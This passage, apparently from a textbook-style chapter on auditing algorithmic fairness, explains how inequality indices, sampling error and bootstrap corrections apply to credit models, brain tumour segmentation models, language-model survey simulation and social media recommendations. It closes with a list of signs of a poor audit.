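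The welfare floor of Heidari and colleagues doesn't require data on group membership, because it adds up benefits over individuals. This makes it useful where a bank can't collect that data. But it doesn't guarantee anything about the gap between groups, and it doesn't stop a model from using group membership if the data include it, as the COMPAS data did.

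## Measuring benefit inequality in real systems

An audit applies these definitions to a system that people actually use. The auditor has many choices to make and usually has incomplete data, so it helps to work in a fixed order:

1. Before seeing any results, write down the benefit values, the groups, the index and the size of gap that would matter.
2. Calculate each group's average benefit, then the index and its parts between and within groups.
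3. Estimate how far these figures could be off by chance.
4. Repeat the calculation with other plausible benefit values.
5. Publish the overall average and the worst-off group's average beside every measure of inequality.

The ten people and two classifiers show why the last two steps matter. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrongful refusal 0, but people disagree about the value of an undeserved approval:

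| Value of an undeserved approval | Gap between groups, C1 | Gap, C2 | Worst-off group, C1 | Worst-off group, C2 | Overall average, C1 | Overall average, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

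C2's gap is never larger than C1's, so ranking the two by gap doesn't depend on the disputed value of an undeserved approval. C2 benefits every group equally only in the last row. Benefit levels are higher under C1 in most rows. If an undeserved approval is worth less than 1.5, even the worst-off group benefits less under C2 than under C1.

### Gaps that arise by chance

Ten people are too few to show how either classifier would treat these groups in future. To see what chance alone could produce, we can shuffle the group labels at random and recalculate the between-group part of GE₂. With G groups and n people, this part averages (G − 1)/(n − 1) of total GE₂ across shuffles. For C1 that is two ninths of 0.2, or 0.044, which is more than the actual 0.025. About 84 per cent of shuffles give a between-group part at least as large as C1's, and 11 per cent give perfect equality between groups,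 as in C2.

By the same formula, using finer groups increases the share of total inequality that appears between groups by chance. Among 1,000 people, this share averages 0.1 per cent with two groups and 3.9 per cent with 40. Since the measured between-group share is often below one per cent, an auditor could easily mistake noise for unfairness.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) find this problem in every summary of group differences they examine, including the plain gap, the variance and generalised entropy. Random errors in a group's average go in both directions, but a squared or absolute difference is never negative, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

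Suppose a bank has 980 Blue applicants and 20 Green ones. It wrongly refuses 98 Blues and wrongly approves another 98, so the Blues' average individual benefit is 1. It wrongly refuses three Greens and wrongly approves one, so the Greens' average is 0.9. The standard error, which measures the typical chance error in an average, is about 0.1 for the Greens and 0.014 for the Blues. A 95 per cent interval for the Blues' lead runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. Relative to what they deserve, the Greens could be getting anywhere from ten more to 30 fewer approvals per hundred people than the Blues.

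If the bank treated both groups alike, samples of this size would still show an average gap of about 0.08 in either direction. The average squared gap would be the sum of the squared standard errors, 0.1² + 0.014² = 0.0102. Lum and colleagues' basic correction subtracts this kind of chance contribution from the estimate. Here the observed squared gap is 0.01, which is smaller, so the corrected estimate is zero. This doesn't prove that the bank is fair, because the interval still includes a gap of 0.3.

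Many auditors estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of 20 Greens and 980 Blues from the original sample, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They do this a thousand times or more and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. This works reasonably well for a gap that can be positive or negative, but badly for a squared gap or an inequality index, because the original sample already contains random error and each new sample adds more. If the true gap were zero, the squared gap in the resamples would average about 0.02.

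Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a model that was equally accurate for every group. Ordinary bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups almost never included the true value of zero, even with the basic correction. When they corrected for both the sampling noise in the data and the noise added by bootstrap resampling, 99.7 per cent of the intervals included zero. They then trained a classifier on the Adult income data. The ordinary intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

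It is better to report a wide interval for a small group and collect more data than to leave the group out, because its members may be the people an audit most needs to protect. With 80 Greens instead of 20, the margin of error would fall by about half.

### What theory guarantees about a sample

Jin and colleagues prove a limit on how far the index in a sample can be from its value in the whole population. They write the benefit as a(D − Y) + c and let r = c/a. For α = 2 and n people drawn independently, with probability at least 1 − δ,

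$$\left|GE_2^{\text{population}}-GE_2^{\text{sample}}\right|\le\frac{4r(r+1)}{(r-1)^3}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of people halves the limit. The theorem applies only when r is above 1, which rules out the usual individual benefit, D − Y + 1, because it is zero for someone wrongly refused. If the benefit is D − Y + 2 instead, r is 2, and the limit for 1,000 people at 95 per cent confidence is 1.12, even though GE₂ can't exceed 0.17 with these benefits.

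The limit is so loose because it has to hold for any population. If a fifth of decisions are wrong, half in each direction, the ordinary 95 per cent margin for 1,000 people is about 0.003. The theorem shows that a large enough sample gives the right answer, but a standard error is more informative for an auditor. A second theorem adds a term for the complexity of the class of models. The term matters when the developer chose the model using the same data.

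Jin and colleagues recommend a small α and a large r because both tend to tighten the limit. Raising r also shrinks the index, which they acknowledge can make unfairness hard to detect. Ease of estimation is a weak reason for choosing α, because α determines whose benefits count most.

### Brain tumour scans

*Fairboard* tested 18 publicly available models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans, most of them entries in a series of competitions held from 2018 to 2023. It ran every model on scans of 648 patients from two American hospital data sets, which produced 11,664 outlines. The ranking excluded 72 patients whose expert outlines marked only swelling, leaving 576.

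They scored each outline on seven performance measures for each of four regions: the whole tumour, the part that brightens with contrast dye, the part that doesn't, and the surrounding swelling. This gave 28 scores per patient for each model. For each model and score, they calculated seven indices of inequality across patients: Gini, Atkinson with ε = 0.5, Theil, Hoover, GE₂, a rescaled coefficient of variation, and the Palma ratio, which divides the top 10 per cent's share by the bottom 40 per cent's.

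More accurate models generally also performed more equally. One model from the 2023 competition ranked first for both accuracy and equality, and the same four models ranked highest whether accuracy counted for 90 per cent of the ranking or 10 per cent. But the relationship was imperfect, and no model guaranteed equal performance.

Performance depended more on the patient than on the model. After the researchers adjusted for six recorded factors, such as age, sex and tumour grade, differences between patients accounted for 31 to 72 per cent of the remaining variation, and differences between models for 4 to 22 per cent. Models did worse for patients who had only a biopsy than for those whose surgeons removed the whole tumour. They also did much worse on some regions of tumours other than glioblastoma, the most common type in the data, though only 55 patients had these other tumours. Models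 outlined whole tumours slightly better in men than in women. Performance also varied with the tumour's position in the brain.

The seven indices partly duplicate each other. GE₂ and the coefficient of variation, for instance, always rank models identically, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A more serious problem is that some of the 28 scores are distances between the model's outline and the expert's, where lower is better. If one model's errors are 1, 1, 1 and 5 mm and another's are all 10 mm, the second counts as perfectly equal even though it is worse for everyone. The Atkinson index normally gives extra weight to the worst-off, but when applied to errors it gives extra weight to the best-served patients.

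The treatment of zeros could also change the ranking. For indices that can't handle them, the researchers shifted all scores so that the lowest became one millionth. If the lowest score is already zero, the shift hardly affects any of these seven indices. If the rule also applies to distributions without a zero, the effect can be large. For example, a model that scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for three patients has a Theil index of 0.03. The shift subtracts almost 0.5 from every score and raises the index to 0.46. A model that fails completely on the first patient, and so scores 0, 0.7 and 0.9, has an index of 0.41 with or without the shift. The first model would then look less equal, although no patient does worse under it.

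### Is accuracy a fair stand-in for benefit?

Every patient wants a correct outline, so accuracy is a reasonable place to start, though it doesn't directly measure health. A common score, the Dice coefficient, is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. If a model draws the edge of a round tumour 1 mm too far out, the score is 0.73 for a tumour of radius 5 mm and 0.93 for one of radius 20 mm. An index would count this difference as inequality, but whether the patient with the small tumour is worse off depends on how doctors use the outline.

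Experts also disagree with each other. *Fairboard* cites Dice scores of about 0.75 to 0.85 between human experts for the part of the tumour that brightens with dye. A model that scores 0.8 on this part may be as good as a second expert. Tumours that are hard for a model to outline may also be hard for a surgeon to remove, so part of the measured inequality may come from the disease.

To measure benefit, a study would have to track how the outline was used in treatment and record whether errors in it changed the operation or the radiation dose, and what happened to the patient. Until someone does this, differences in accuracy between groups are best used to identify patients whose scans need an extra check.

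### Language models and the values of 59 countries

Some social scientists use language models to imitate survey respondents, which is cheaper than interviewing people. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works equally well for different countries. They gave nine open models, all from 2024 or earlier, a profile such as a woman aged 18 to 24 in a particular country, and asked 160 questions from the World Values Survey. They calculated accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the model's spread of answers was from that of real respondents.

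Four indices measured inequality between countries: the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy, the ratio of the lowest to the highest, the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation. All four gave similar results. The coefficient of variation ranged from 0.0286 to 0.0546, and average accuracy from 0.538 to 0.739. Models generally did better for richer countries and those with more internet use, and worse for countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. In the survey, over 95 per cent of Iraqis and about 60 per cent of Americans said they trusted their family completely, but one model predicted about 40 per cent for both.

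That model, GLM-4-9B, had the highest average accuracy, 0.739, with a coefficient of variation of 0.0486. ChatGLM3-6B was the most equal, with a coefficient of 0.0286, but its average accuracy was only about 0.68. The standard deviation between countries was about 0.036 for GLM-4-9B and 0.019 for ChatGLM3-6B. A country two standard deviations below GLM-4-9B's average would have an accuracy of 0.67, roughly ChatGLM3-6B's average, so GLM-4-9B probably serves most countries better despite being less equal.

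Jian and colleagues report equality alongside accuracy because a uniformly poor model would otherwise look good. Their combined score, which ranks ChatGLM3-6B first, still has this problem. It is the square root of the average divergence times the coefficient of variation, with lower values better. A model that was equally poor for every country would have no variation, so it would score zero, the best possible result.

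Giving the models real answers to related questions usually improved both accuracy and equality, and in one version lowered GLM-4-9B's coefficient of variation to 0.0255. Asking questions in the local language also usually raised accuracy, but for some models the gains went mainly to particular language groups, which shifted inequality between groups instead of reducing it.

None of this measures benefit directly. Jordanians gain from an accurate imitation of their views only if someone uses it well to make decisions that affect them.

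### Social media and product experiments

In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues at Twitter (2022) used inequality indices to study attention. They counted views, clicks, likes, replies and shares in August 2021 for tweets by more than 100 million authors. A view required at least half of a tweet to be on the screen for at least half a second. Shares were the most unequally distributed. Recommendations to people who didn't follow the author were more skewed among authors with few followers.

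These figures measure how much attention authors receive, not what readers gain. Zero inequality is not a sensible target, because nobody thinks that all 100 million authors should get equal attention. The indices are more useful for comparing recommendation algorithms. Ghosh and colleagues, who also studied Twitter, counted likes and retweets instead of views, partly because a platform could reduce inequality in views by showing people more low-quality tweets.

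LinkedIn has used the Atkinson index in A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users. Suppose a new version increases visits from 10 to 12 for half of users and reduces them from 4 to 2 for the other half. The average stays at 7, so an ordinary comparison of averages shows no effect, but inequality rises. Based on thousands of experiments, *Fairness through Experimentation* reports that changes with no effect on the average often still affect some users, and that effects on inequality are often unintended. According to Ghosh and colleagues, LinkedIn avoids versions that increase overall inequality. These tests measure how a change affects the use of a product, which may differ from benefit. For example, notifications can bring people back more often without making them better off.

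People outside a platform can measure less than those inside it. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) examined recommendations on X, formerly Twitter, during the US presidential election. For accounts that users didn't follow, the average Gini coefficient of exposure was above 0.45, and it was highest in the feeds of right-leaning users. A high coefficient means that a few accounts received much of the exposure. It doesn't show whether the platform favoured left- or right-wing authors.

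### What the software calculates

Lum and colleagues also compared fairness toolkits as they stood in 2022. IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT summarised differences between groups with generalised entropy. Microsoft's Fairlearn used the highest and lowest group results, and Google's Fairness Indicators displayed charts and tables for users to interpret. Neither Fairlearn nor LiFT gave a margin of error for its summary.

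The version of generalised entropy that Lum and colleagues set out counts every group equally, whatever its size. A small minority's disadvantage therefore affects this figure much more than it affects the population-weighted between-group part. An auditor who copies a figure from a toolkit should find out which version it is and what data it was calculated from, since an index of group accuracy measures unequal accuracy even if the software labels it "fairness".

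### Signs of a poor audit

A single number can mislead if it is reported without explanation. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that wrongly marks 2 per cent of Black defendants and 1 per cent of white defendants as high-risk. The difference of one percentage point looks small, but Black defendants are twice as likely to suffer the mistake. Yeh and colleagues generally prefer ratios. But a ratio, like an inequality index, changes if one counts benefits instead of harms. In this example, 98 and 99 per cent of defendants avoid the mistake, a ratio of almost 1. Publishing both rates, and the number of people behind each, lets readers work out the difference and both ratios.

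Another sign is that nobody can show when the auditor chose the benefit values. *Fairboard*'s seven indices and 28 scores allow 196 measures of inequality for each model, even without changing the benefit values or the groups. A company that tried them all could probably find one that favoured its product. A dated plan makes this harder, as does publishing every combination the auditor tried.

Readers should also distrust any report of equality that omits the average. If a bank halves every loan, every scale-invariant index stays the same.

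The hardest fault to detect is data that leaves people out. Suppose 100 Blues and 100 Greens want a loan, but a confusing online form makes 40 Greens give up. The bank approves 50 of the 100 Blues who apply and 30 of the 60 Greens. Both approval rates are 50 per cent, although only 30 per cent of the Greens who wanted a loan got one. Real studies have similar gaps. Lazovich and colleagues left out authors with no followers and those whose tweets the system never selected for display, while Ghosh and colleagues kept only people who tweeted at least once every month of the year. A larger sample of the same kind would still exclude these people. The auditor has to count everyone who began an application or posted a tweet, and record a benefit of zero for those who got nothing.
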